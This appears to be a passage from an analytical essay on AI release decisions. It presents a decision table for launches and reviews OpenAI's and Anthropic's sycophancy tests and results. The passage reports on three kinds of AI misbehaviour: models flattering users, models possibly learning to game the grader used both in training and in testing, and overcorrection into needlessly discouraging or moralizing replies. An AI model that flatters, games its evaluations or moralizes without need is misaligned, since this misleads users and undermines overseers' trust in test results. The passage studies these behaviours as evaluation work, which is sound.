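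The right decision is less clear when nobody can measure the problem in time. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals alone, even when A/B tests look good. This is stricter than the compromise, and probably right when the possible harm is serious. For a minor matter of style, it would let testers impose too much of their own taste on users.

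### A release decision table

The table applies when the team has chosen its guardrails and margins in advance. A guardrail is inconclusive if the test rules out neither an acceptable result nor an unacceptable one.

| Preference gain | Guardrails | Expert objection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All pass | None | Release in steps and keep monitoring |
| Yes | All pass | Concerns something the guardrails measure | Add the expert's examples to the test and rerun it; release if the model still passes |
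| Yes | All pass | Concerns something no guardrail measures | Hold until the team has measured it |
| Yes | Inconclusive | None | Collect more data before a full release |
| Yes | Inconclusive | Concerns the same behaviour | Hold, and look for the cause while collecting more data |
| Yes | At least one fails | With or without | Don't release; fix the fault and test again |
| No | All pass | None | Release only for another benefit, such as lower cost or better safety |
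| No | Any result | Yes | Keep the old model |

HH belongs in the third row. It had passed every test that could stop a launch, but none of those tests covered the testers' concern. The table doesn't settle every case. If the old model has a dangerous fault, for example, releasing a replacement with a smaller fault may be better than waiting.

### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results that August. On a fixed set of conversations that could provoke flattery, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI checked a random sample of answers and found sycophancy 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These tests measured the behaviour that the April A/B test had missed, and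 their results agreed well with the offline result.

One weakness is that OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the test scores, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader. Having people judge a sample of the answers would show how much of the improvement was real.

Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". Without a confidence interval, readers can't tell whether the tests ruled out a rise or were too small to detect one.

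OpenAI created release tests for mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025. Its safety reports on ChatGPT's default models in May and August 2026 include results for both, but neither report has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has also introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from wide use by its own staff.

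Anthropic uses several kinds of sycophancy test, and they can give very different impressions of the same model. In one, a Claude model plays the user for dozens of exchanges and another model grades the conversation. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. In another, each model continued real conversations in which an older Claude may already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic thinks Haiku 4.5 did better because its training emphasised pushing back, which users can find excessive.

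Anthropic has also measured sycophancy after release. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% when they didn't, so tests with a single question probably understate the problem. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations with similar pressure. In a test that continued real sycophantic conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the fall came from this training, because much else had changed between the models.

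A developer can also overcorrect for sycophancy. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Publishing both results makes it harder to pass off needless negativity as honesty.

OpenAI has since faced other conflicts between its tests. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable responses in simulated conversations about emotional reliance fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. That is about seven times as many bad responses, although OpenAI says the change was not statistically significant. In August, OpenAI reported a statistically significant fall from 96.7% to 90.1% on self-harm for its updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times, live experiments showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI released the model and said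 it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

The August decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. OpenAI measured the behaviour in two ways and published the conflicting results. The new model still did better on self-harm than the May version, which scored 85.2%, and the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and OpenAI did not publish the size of its live test or an interval for the result, so the test may have been too small to detect an increase. By the rule in the table, OpenAI should have held back the release unless the live test was large enough to rule out an unacceptable increase.
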